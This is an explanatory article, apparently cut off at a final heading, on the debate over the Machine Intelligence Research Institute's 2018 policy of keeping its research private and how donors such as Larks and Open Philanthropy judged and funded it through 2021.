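# Criticism of research secrecy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018–2021

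## What did MIRI decide to keep private in 2018, and why?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that for most of its history did research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems more capable than people to pursue goals that are good for people. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private. MIRI relied on donations, and its donors and the reviewers who advised them now had to judge the group without being able to read its main work. Some objected to the decision and others defended it. The argument continued into October 2021, when Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, described the secrecy she had experienced inside the organisation before 2018.

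Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI, it was first called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such an AI with human values would be a separate problem, and the group turned most of its research to it. It took its present name in 2013. In the *June 2015 Newsletter* (2015), Luke Muehlhauser announced that Nate Soares would succeed him as executive director on 1 June. Soares wrote in *Introductions* (2015) that he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while still working at Google. He was running MIRI when it adopted the new policy, and he signed the announcement.

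### Agent foundations and the newer research

Agent foundations is MIRI's older and largely published line of research, mathematical work on how a reasoning agent should think and decide. Because little is known about how future superintelligent systems will be designed, MIRI's agenda for this work, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, proposes groundwork that might make such systems easier to align later. One result is logical induction. Ordinary probability theory gives no guidance on how unsure to be about a mathematical fact that nobody has had time to work out, such as whether a very distant digit of pi is 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such statements (about 10% for the digit) and improves them the longer it runs. Its five authors, including Soares and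 Taylor, called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

MIRI valued such work because it aimed at what Soares (2018) called "deconfusion", a reason that outsiders often missed. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, the post that announced the secrecy policy, he defined this as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, for example, he could not make sense of the fact that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He valued logical induction for the same reason. It provided a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical statements, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. He did not expect machine-learning engineers to have a use for it.

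Around 2017 MIRI began another line of research, based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. The aim was still deconfusion, but this work involved writing software to test intuitions, so MIRI needed engineers. In its appeal to donors that December, MIRI (2017) hoped to hire around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. The technical details would stay private, and Soares made only the themes public. One was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains modern neural networks through repeated small corrections. MIRI also wanted to work out parts of cognition that people could see into, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into a computer environment. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the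 search for new foundations, the part that had excited him most, had "largely failed".

### The policy of 22 November 2018

MIRI called its new rule "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of its researchers' results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them, and MIRI would usually base that decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. In most of science, by contrast, researchers publish unless they have a reason not to.

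MIRI still published some of its research. Its newsletter four days later (MIRI, 2018) pointed readers to the complete *Embedded Agency*, a public introduction to agent foundations by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. But MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described the policy as applying to its research overall, not only to the new software projects. It added that a larger share of the year's work was private than Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had expected.

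MIRI was already keeping some projects private on a provisional basis before its November 2018 policy made this the standing rule for most results. In April 2017, it said in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that some exploratory work would stay out of public view "at least through late 2017", and that it would consider moving projects back into the open that autumn. Its main worry then was that results might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and so leave less time for alignment research. In *2017 in review* (2018), published six days after the policy was announced, MIRI acknowledged that it had been withholding more and more of its results since early 2017.

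### Soares's reasons

Soares said he was conveying how he thought about the decision, not giving "an argument that would cause any rational person to take the same strategy". His explanation described MIRI's outlook but gave donors who did not already share it little independent reason to trust it.

The first reason he listed was the need to move quickly. He saw AGI as a likely cause of catastrophe, did not know when it would arrive, and reported that many at MIRI found the recent speed of machine learning progress somewhat alarming. He also believed that deconfusion has to happen partly in sequence, because some confusions can be resolved only after others, so lost time is hard to make up. He thought most of the effort inspired by worry about AGI was already going into outreach and building up the field, so MIRI would do more good by working directly on the research.

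Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on his electrical experiments, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed their content in a few lines of mathematics. Practical scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares compared MIRI's current output, at best, to the notes. He added that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI had written them, so he doubted that they benefited much. That argument is weaker for the few outsiders who were working on the same confusions, and Soares granted that the policy would hurt collaboration with them. One of them, TurnTrout, commented on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a link to the announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong. TurnTrout was preparing a dissertation on related questions and found it frustrating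 to think of duplicating MIRI's existing insights, but still thought the policy might be beneficial.

Writing for outsiders takes time, and imagining an audience takes attention. Soares thought people don't notice how much effort they put into how their work will look until they have spent a long time in a closed room. He compared the benefit of privacy to that of the "stealth mode" in which some start-up founders work, but did not regard this gain in focus as a major consideration on its own. In April 2017, MIRI noted that the benefits of writing and the resulting papers would often outweigh the effort of explaining its work. By late 2018, Soares no longer saw explaining MIRI's ideas as a priority, and the effort now outweighed the benefits.

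Soares feared that MIRI's ideas might be dangerous, because an insight into alignment could also help somebody build more capable AI. People in the field call true information whose spread could cause harm an infohazard, a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading such information. He included idea hazards, in which a general idea creates the risk without any detailed plan. For example, the mere idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be enough guidance for a team with the right skills. Bostrom left open how common such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness, so the concept cannot settle whether MIRI's research was an infohazard.

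Soares did not know either, and he explained the difficulty with two comparisons. The first was to interval arithmetic. Computers normally round numbers, and the errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and returns bounds on the answer. For example, if a number is between 3.9 and 4.1, it gives a square root between about 1.97 and 2.03. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and it doesn't help anyone train a bigger neural network. Soares wrote that if insights into alignment turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

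Soares gave probability theory as a contrasting example. It cannot identify photographs of cats on its own, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Yet probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning. An idea about alignment might likewise look harmless for years and then lead to more powerful AI. Because it is very hard to predict an idea's consequences, he favoured "conservatism and delay", possibly for a very long time.

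He supported this with the general history of science and named no MIRI result that had sped up AI. MIRI could also be cautious about work that posed no visible threat. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley group that taught reasoning workshops and ran events with MIRI. She recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was safe to release, although it contained no practical engineering.

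The danger of publishing and the need for haste are also in tension. If AGI is close, its builders will probably use existing deep learning and have no time to exploit a new theory, so publishing does little harm. They would have time if AGI is far off, but then MIRI has less reason to hurry. Soares acknowledged the first point, but said that people at MIRI disagreed about the timing and that he would not commit to a course that was safe only if AGI came soon.

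Soares's remaining reason was that secrecy about potentially dangerous ideas would speed up research. He reported that researchers tended to shy away from ideas they knew might be hazardous, and that the ideas they avoided might include most of the insights they were looking for. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would get out except perhaps after a long and irritating approval process. Researchers told MIRI that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety only before a wider release. (Taylor's later account dealt with secrecy between colleagues, a separate issue.) The effect is plausible, though the evidence is what participants, including Soares, said about their own thinking; he gave no numbers and did not compare results.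 Davidmanheim, another commenter under Bensinger's post, recognised the effect from biosecurity, where specialists avoid discussing their worries in public in case they prompt bad actors to look into them.

Soares also wrote that MIRI gained from this arrangement even when its fears turned out to be "paranoid or silly". Researchers who feared their ideas were dangerous could feel freer working in private, whether or not they were right. This matters for the criticism that followed, because testing the claim of danger requires someone to look at the ideas. MIRI's wish to work quickly, the low value of rough notes and the effort of explaining the work are reasons of convenience that would hold even if every idea were harmless. A donor can weigh them without seeing the research.

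### The costs he conceded

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, with fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- It would do less to speed up researchers elsewhere, who would not get its insights as they arose.
- Visitors and outside scientists would give it less useful feedback.
- Funding would be harder to raise, because it would be "harder for prospective donors to know whether our work is worth supporting".
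- Keeping secrets has social costs of its own and takes administrative effort.

Soares expected the drawbacks to be substantial overall. MIRI would try to make up some of the loss in recruiting, and he was not very worried about the effect on other researchers' progress. MIRI would probably "pay in full" for the rest, including the loss of funding. Ben Pace commented on LessWrong that the policy was sensible for a group that cared only about research progress but "a very bad strategy from the perspective of outreach". Donald Hobson said Soares had left out beginners who were learning the subject from MIRI's publications and might join it in five years. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

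The secrecy soon made it harder for donors to judge MIRI's progress. MIRI had been forecasting its progress in each branch of its research, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and publishing a score afterwards. The forecasts in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) already left out work that it did not expect to make public soon. For 2018, decision theory scored 2 against a forecast of 3, and research on how an agent can model a world that contains it scored 1 against a forecast of 3. MIRI warned that these scores were not a good proxy for its overall progress, and it made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose. Outsiders could no longer tell whether MIRI had made little progress or had kept its progress private. Larks, a forum author who compared alignment charities for donors every year, faced the same difficulty.

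Soares wrote that MIRI had not adopted the policy years before because of these drawbacks. He thought it could accept them in 2018, partly because outreach was less its particular strength than it had been in "the pre-Puerto-Rico days". The phrase refers to a conference that the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Soares had helped write MIRI's technical agenda in preparation for the conference, which produced an open letter on research priorities. Money had also become less of a constraint, though it still was one to some extent.

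The accounts support what he said about money. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and spent just under $2.1 million. About 42% of that income was cryptocurrency donated during a boom, so MIRI could not count on a repeat. Even so, it took in just over $5.1 million in 2018 and spent about $3.75 million. When it opened its yearly fundraiser four days after the announcement, it had reserves for about a year and a half at its planned 2019 budget of $4.8 million (MIRI 2018). The fundraiser had targets of $500,000 and $1.2 million, and raised $951,000. Donors kept giving after the announcement, though matching campaigns drove much of that sum and nobody knows how much the same donors would have given to a more open MIRI.

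## How did Larks judge a charity whose research could not be read?

Larks had reviewed AI safety charities for donors every year since 2016, on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He worked at a hedge fund and compared his reviews to the work of a securities analyst and of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. As far as he knew, nobody else was doing this for AI safety. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019*, a Slate Star Codex blog post for donors with little time to do their own research, directed them to his review and suggested that anyone who only wanted his favourites could search the page for "conclusions".

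### How the review worked

Larks read the papers each group had produced over the year, judged how good they were and compared them with the group's budget. He gave little weight to outreach, partly because papers are much easier to measure and partly because he thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers through good published work. He credited a paper only once, so although MIRI's work on logical induction was a large part of why he endorsed the group in 2016, he looked for something new in 2017.

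*Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a reader's response to a later edition, approves of Larks doing more than count papers, but points out that his conclusions then depend on what makes alignment research valuable. Its author found it very hard to say which work from 2012 had advanced the field, even years later. Readers therefore had to trust Larks' judgment even for groups that published everything.

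He also compared the charities' runways, or how long each could keep going without new money. From 2019 he calculated this by dividing a charity's cash and pledged funding by its planned spending for the next year. He used the result as a rough measure of how urgently the charity needed donations. He thought a year's reserves gave a charity plenty of time to raise more, and that a charity with very large reserves might "go rogue" because it no longer needed to convince donors. But he also thought that if donors were too strict, a charity that wanted a longer runway than they would fund might cut its work to make the money last. If donors then lowered their target again, the charity could eventually shrink to nothing.

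Larks knew that judging groups on past results favoured older ones, and he defended this. He thought a new charity should get its money from people who know it well, then turn to a larger pool of less expert donors once outsiders can verify its quality, much as a start-up does when it goes public. MIRI was eighteen years old in 2018, but under the new policy only people close to it could check most of its current work.

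Larks was fairly close to MIRI. He had been a summer fellow there when it was still the Singularity Institute, had donated for many years and had friends on the staff. He disclosed all of this and said his only financial tie to the groups he reviewed was as a donor. He also had friends at most of the other groups, and joked that readers worried about bias should give extra weight to the few where he had no friends. He showed the groups drafts of their sections, and thanked MIRI for being generous with its time.

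Larks had a high opinion of MIRI's research before 2018 and thought hardly anyone else would do it, even among people worried about AI. In 2017 he called MIRI a long-shot bet on its own view of how AI would develop, and made it a significant donation. But he was already having trouble judging its work. When he asked for the year's main achievements, MIRI pointed him to posts on its research forum. He treated these as work in progress and waited for finished papers before giving credit. He warned that if MIRI carried on like this, it might do a lot of valuable work that outsiders could not assess.

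### The dilemma of 2018

A year later, Larks found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" for 2018, apart from a few pieces, most of which explained or defended its existing ideas. He found *Embedded Agency*, for example, very intuitive, but thought it contained little that was new to people who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers. He had understood that MIRI's secret research would largely be in addition to its existing programmes, so he was surprised that nearly all of them were becoming secret. He also knew of at least one result from 2010 that MIRI had withheld for similar reasons and, as far as he knew, had never released. He wondered whether anyone there still remembered it.

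Larks accepted much of MIRI's case for secrecy, including its concerns about dangerous ideas and about researchers avoiding risky topics when they expect to publish. If saving the world required secret research, someone would have to do it, and he didn't know of anyone much better placed than MIRI. He also thought that donors who refused to fund secret work would give researchers a financial incentive to reveal dangerous ideas.

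But donors who pay whenever a group says "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret" will sooner or later pay a charlatan. Larks listed other reasons a group might have for not publishing. It might have "failed to produce anything publishable", or its members might enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they had exciting secrets. They might be slacking off, or doing something bad and hoping not to get caught. Most of these do not require anyone to lie. In 2019 he added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. He did not find this very reassuring, because talented teams have often spent years in isolation on work that turned out to be pointless.

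Larks also worried about the field as a whole. He thought AI safety grew through a cycle. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attract newcomers. Solving some of those problems brings prestige, which attracts more people. If MIRI hid its best work, the field would look unproductive and new researchers would have less reason to join. This would happen even if MIRI's secret research was excellent and every donor knew it.

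### What silence can tell a donor

How much should a donor's confidence fall when a group stops publishing? The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, and is not Larks' own. Suppose a donor is 70% sure that a group is productive. While the group is open, it has an 80% chance of publishing something strong in a given year if it is productive, and a 20% chance if it isn't. A year passes with nothing strong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the group is productive is now

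0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37.

The donor's confidence has fallen from 70% to 37%. But if the group has a policy of publishing nothing, it will be silent whether or not it is productive, so the donor learns nothing from a silent year and should stay at 70%, even after five such years.

The decision to adopt such a policy can still be evidence. Say that an unproductive group has a 40% chance of adopting it, because secrecy hides failure, and a productive group has a 20% chance. When the donor hears of the policy, the probability falls to

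0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

If productive groups are more likely to adopt secrecy, because they have dangerous ideas to protect, swapping the same numbers raises the probability that a secretive group is productive to about 0.82. MIRI's stated reasons fit this case, while Larks' list of alternatives gives grounds for thinking that unproductive groups are more likely to adopt secrecy. MIRI's later silence could not show which was right. If donors reliably fund groups that say they need secrecy, unproductive groups have more to gain from saying so, and the claim becomes worse evidence that a group is productive. A donor could therefore think MIRI was probably productive and still have a policy of not funding secret work.

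### Remedies that fell short

Larks looked for ways to fund secret research without relying on blind trust. Donors could do this if the researchers were "impeccably deontologically moral people", who keep to moral rules such as honesty even when breaking them seems likely to do more good, and if donors understood and trusted their moral code. He did not think this was true of MIRI. He did not mean this as a special criticism, since he said the same of many other organisations, and he gave no examples of misconduct. Even perfect honesty would solve only part of the problem, because researchers can be wrong about how valuable their own work is.

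He also considered having large donors read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. Unlike trusting the researchers' character, this would let someone outside the team notice poor work. If small donors still weren't convinced, the charity could decide that it didn't need their money. Larks saw no sign that MIRI had such an arrangement with large donors. If it did, he wrote, it was keeping that secret from him.

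Finally, Larks asked whether MIRI's employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret. Leaks might expose serious misconduct, but they would do little to reveal the more ordinary problem of research making no progress, since employees who believed in the work would see nothing to report. Of his proposed remedies, Larks kept only the one that relied on the researchers' moral character in his 2019 review, and he again thought MIRI did not meet that standard.

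### What he decided

Larks wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before seeing his, so he encoded his decisions in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. "MIRI" becomes "ZVEV", and applying the cipher again restores the original.

In his encoded 2018 conclusion, Larks wrote that he had given to MIRI for many years because its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace, but that he "cannot in good faith do so this year given their lack of disclosure". He added that MIRI already had large reserves and a larger budget than any other group, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

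Larks gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, whose work had impressed him with its quality and volume. He also gave to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies several kinds of catastrophe and had produced a lot on very little money. GCRI spent $140,000 in 2018, less than 4% of what MIRI spent. Larks also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, so he would see the results before he paid.

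MIRI's finances changed a great deal over the next three years:

| Review | Spent that year | Planned for the next year | Cash and pledges | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.75m | $4.8m | not given | about 1.5 years (MIRI's estimate) |
| 2019 | $6.0m | $6.8m | $9.35m | about 1.4 years |
| 2020 | $7.5m | $6.5m | $13.38m | about 2.1 years |
| 2021 | about $7.5m | about $6m | about $30m | about 5 years |

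In 2019 Larks repeated his "good faith" sentence almost word for word. He still mentioned MIRI's large budget, but no longer its reserves. MIRI had $9.35 million in hand and planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020, which gave it a runway of about 1.4 years. By then he was sceptical only of charities that wanted much more than 18 months, so MIRI was within his limit. He gave to CHAI again even though it had about 2.2 years of runway, which he thought might make its need less urgent. Runway therefore cannot explain why he turned MIRI down. MIRI's budget was about three times CHAI's, which may have influenced him, but the first reason he gave was its lack of disclosure.

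MIRI still published some research that year, and Larks gave it credit for what he could read. He called *Risks from Learned Optimization* excellent. The paper, led by MIRI's Evan Hubinger, is about trained AI systems that develop goals of their own. Larks gave little weight to MIRI's report that its progress had been slower than expected, because he thought such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or "salesy" an organisation is and could not replace papers he could judge himself.

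He also saw a sign that MIRI was becoming isolated. Two academic philosophers had criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how a rational agent should choose. Larks thought most of their objections were mistaken. But the philosophers convinced him that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they were attacking, and he suspected that secrecy had made this isolation worse. MIRI asked him to mention that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had recently accepted one of its papers on the subject.

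Larks was warmer about MIRI in 2020 but made the same decision. He wrote that it seemed to have good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong. He picked out three forum posts by its researchers as insightful. But he could not support funding a large organisation "without tangible evidence for many years". Not publishing under a standing policy is not evidence of failure, as the calculation above shows. But a track record becomes less useful with age, as staff leave and projects change, and by then most of MIRI's dated from before 2018. Larks planned a significant donation to CHAI and another to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to projects that individual donors would struggle to find.

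Just after he published that review, MIRI announced that its 2017 projects had largely failed and that it was changing direction. Larks added a note on 25 December 2020 saying he had not had time to absorb the news.

By the 2021 review, MIRI was winding those projects down and most of its engineers had left. Larks wrote that this did not significantly change his opinion, because he had never given the secret programme much credit. He had avoided funding a project that failed, but by the same rule he would also have avoided funding a secret project that succeeded. He still found MIRI very difficult to evaluate. He was also puzzled that Yudkowsky, in a published discussion, wished for a secret team of five good machine learning researchers to try out ideas, and asked, "Isn't that MIRI?"

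Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest during the year, and another ethical obligation prevented him from revealing them all. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict with any group in the review. MIRI needed small donors less than before because large cryptocurrency gifts had brought its funds to about $30 million, and it did not hold a fundraiser that year.

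## Was it reasonable to fund MIRI anyway?

Some of the replies to Larks' 2019 review defended MIRI, though none of them disputed that outsiders knew little about its main research.

### Trusting the researchers

The longest reply came from a reader who had endorsed donating to MIRI for years and still did. They had never relied on outside experts to vouch for MIRI, and had found most of its technical papers confusing until *Embedded Agency* explained what the research was for. Their confidence came from MIRI's published philosophy and its early recognition that AI might threaten human survival. When MIRI stopped publishing most of its results, they lost little of what had persuaded them, and they did not worry that it would abuse its secrecy.

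The commenter pointed out that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, which was a real result. That is some evidence that MIRI becomes secretive when it has something to protect. The commenter's other example, an unpublished solution reported by Soares, was weaker. Soares had said that, working privately, he had solved the initial version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is the problem of how an agent can justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. The commenter trusted him, but a donor who didn't already trust Soares could learn little from his report.

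The commenter was amused that Larks worried in one paragraph that MIRI might have no good research, and in the next that it was hiding its best research. But Larks did not know which was true, and either would be bad.

The commenter also gave more weight than Larks did to MIRI's admission of slow progress in 2019, since a group trying to mislead its donors would more likely have told them that everything was fine. Without such reports, the commenter would have feared learning after five years that MIRI had long known its research was doomed. MIRI announced the failure about a year later, which counts in favour of its honesty. But MIRI later recalled that in December 2019 it had also described its progress as "steady". Even honest reports can mislead donors when researchers misjudge their own work, and donors reading this one could not have known how close MIRI was to giving up on the approach.

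MIRI's staff were willing to talk about subjects other than their private research. In November 2019, Shlegeris invited questions on any subject in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, and he did not clear his answers with colleagues. He spent about half his time on technical work, most of it private, and warned that he could not answer many questions about it.

Even the commenter who defended MIRI thought its secrecy was "pretty bad from the perspective of public discourse". They expected it to harm long-term coordination among people worried about AI and wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results.

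In a separate forum exchange, someone compared MIRI's position to academic tenure, because Yudkowsky had publicly shown that he understood the alignment problem and donors had then paid him to keep working on it. On this view, donors can fund a researcher's secret work without believing its conclusions. This is a good argument for paying Yudkowsky's salary, but it is less convincing for a budget of $6 million or more, much of which paid for newer staff who had no comparable public record.

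### Counting only the public work

A researcher who published most of their MIRI-funded work thought it fair to judge alignment groups by their public output alone, but objected to automatically ruling out a group because it had a secrecy policy. They compared private research to management overhead, which donors would rather not pay for, though a charity with high overhead can still be a better choice than one with low overhead. Another commenter noted that their own work at MIRI was public.

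Larks already did something close to this when he compared the research he could read with a group's whole budget. An example with invented numbers shows how badly MIRI can fare under this approach. Suppose a charity spends $6 million a year, and other groups could have produced its public research for $2 million. A donor who counts only the public work is paying three times the going rate. For the donation to break even, the secret work must be worth $4 million of ordinary research on average. If the donor thinks it has a 10% chance of being worth anything, it must be worth $40 million when it succeeds. Someone who thinks MIRI might help prevent a catastrophe could accept those odds, but the public papers alone would not justify the donation.

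The comparison with overhead is also imperfect, because managers and accountants help a charity produce its public work, while a secret project may contribute nothing to it. Donors could not judge the secret research by the public papers either, because MIRI described those papers as "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

Donors also need to consider what their own money will add. When MIRI opened its December 2019 fundraiser, with a goal of $1 million, it had added eight research staff in two years and a ninth was due to start in February (MIRI 2019). It had planned to hire mostly engineers, whom it needed for its private projects. Extra donations were therefore likely to pay for more secret work, even if MIRI's existing public research was good value. A donor who liked one researcher's papers could in principle fund that person directly. Larks had considered this in 2016 but preferred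 to fund organisations for the sake of accountability.

### What outside checking had achieved

The long comment also argued that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work when it was open. Most academics and companies took no interest, and the few people who engaged with it, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the forum writer Wei Dai, mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. The commenter therefore thought MIRI had lost little useful criticism through secrecy. Another reader replied that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had evaluated the research and given MIRI a substantial grant because of logical induction.

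Open Philanthropy's record shows how much difference a readable result could make. In 2016 it asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five papers and results, all on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the first four. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

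The reviewers thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but unremarkable, although one paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, stood out. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

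Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its assessment, valued MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, and thought the field would benefit from people with an unusual approach who looked for ways that standard methods could fail.

John_Maxwell made a similar argument for variety in a comment on Bensinger's link to the 2018 announcement. He described NASA having three teams write the same software independently, so that the system can follow the majority if one program has a bug. Separate AI safety teams might likewise catch one another's mistakes. This supports funding an unusual group, but secrecy removes part of the benefit, because outsiders cannot compare MIRI's approach with their own or combine the best parts of both.

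In 2017 Dewey published a longer explanation of his doubts about MIRI's older agenda. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming the research matured and there was relatively little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other approaches to leave less for it to contribute. One alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people had demonstrated or approved. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the agenda.

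Dewey recognised that work can be valuable even if experts ignore it. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was an important advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He also thought that 1% was too low a probability that MIRI's view was closer to the truth than his own. He supported funding the agenda at roughly its existing scale, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it, but was ambivalent about funding its growth.

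Soares answered him publicly, comparing the mistakes MIRI worried about to a choice in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text. The choice looked minor, but it was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Readers could judge each side's reasons in this dispute, which they could not do for the private projects.

Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI a larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, partly because of a favourable review. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes a very positive assessment of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had not found anyone else of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisors were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw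 a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also funded other groups in the field by then, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like too strong an endorsement.

The commenter was right that few outsiders had examined MIRI's work, but wrong to conclude that losing those few would matter little. One expert who was able to study one result helped raise a funder's yearly support to two and a half times what it had been. When reminded of this, the commenter said it was a reason for MIRI to keep writing up some clear results.

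### Who paid after the policy changed

Small donors kept giving to MIRI after the 2018 announcement. The fundraiser that followed met its first target but not its second. In its final count, MIRI (2018) reported 345 donors, who gave about $2,700 each on average.

Open Philanthropy increased its support. Its general grants to MIRI, which came to about $14.6 million, were as follows:

| Awarded | Amount | Period | Basis for the amount |
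|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff judgement after a technical review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Renewal after a favourable review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee vote |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee vote |

The 2019 figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November, so about $10.4 million of the total came after MIRI adopted its secrecy policy. MIRI (2020) called the last grant its largest to date and expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6,243,750 of the grant. The rest was to come from Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency trading platform, but Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him and other funders replaced his share.

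A committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors set the size of its 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read and discussed material the charities submitted, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the charities. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. It was trying this method because it had found it hard to understand these charities well enough to oversee them properly. It also warned that individual donors sometimes believed it had investigated the charities more deeply than it had. A small donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did may have relied on a less thorough check than they supposed.

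Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) offers no new technical assessment and refers readers to earlier accounts for the basic advantages and drawbacks of funding MIRI. Open Philanthropy did the same for the much larger 2020 grant. Its detailed technical review had covered agent foundations, but MIRI's largest effort was now the private research it had begun in 2017. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, and to want a stronger, easier-to-evaluate case for its research. Secrecy made it harder for MIRI to provide such a case, at least in public.

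Other funders gave less. The Long-Term Future Fund, which Larks also supported, gave MIRI an unrestricted $50,000 in its first round of 2019 and another $100,000 in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains that the fund's managers chose the 21 grantees in that first round through independent votes and discussion. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) justified a $68,200 grant to another group, Rethink Priorities, partly on the grounds that the group published its work frequently. The fund evidently valued openness without making it a condition of support. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020, half of what MIRI had expected.

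Between January and late December 2020, MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, more than two-thirds of its total for the period, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted its plans to be more solid before it made its case to donors.

Large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021 then made MIRI much less dependent on any of these funders. Given its spending that year, the growth in its reserves implies roughly $24 million in new money and pledges.

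Neither Open Philanthropy's accounts of its 2019 and 2020 grants nor MIRI's announcement of the 2020 grant mentions any of these funders reading the private research. The committee's outside advisors may have known something about the work, but that would not have helped other donors unless the advisors said so. Larks had proposed that large donors read the secret research and vouch for it. There was a precedent in the 2016 review, when logical induction was still confidential and MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who wrote assessments for Open Philanthropy. Christiano had previously collaborated with MIRI, so he was well qualified to understand the result but less independent than an ordinary referee. A similar arrangement after 2018 would have given donors better evidence than a vote based on material that MIRI had submitted, especially once a single funder was paying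 for more than half of MIRI's budget.

### What MIRI later said about the private research

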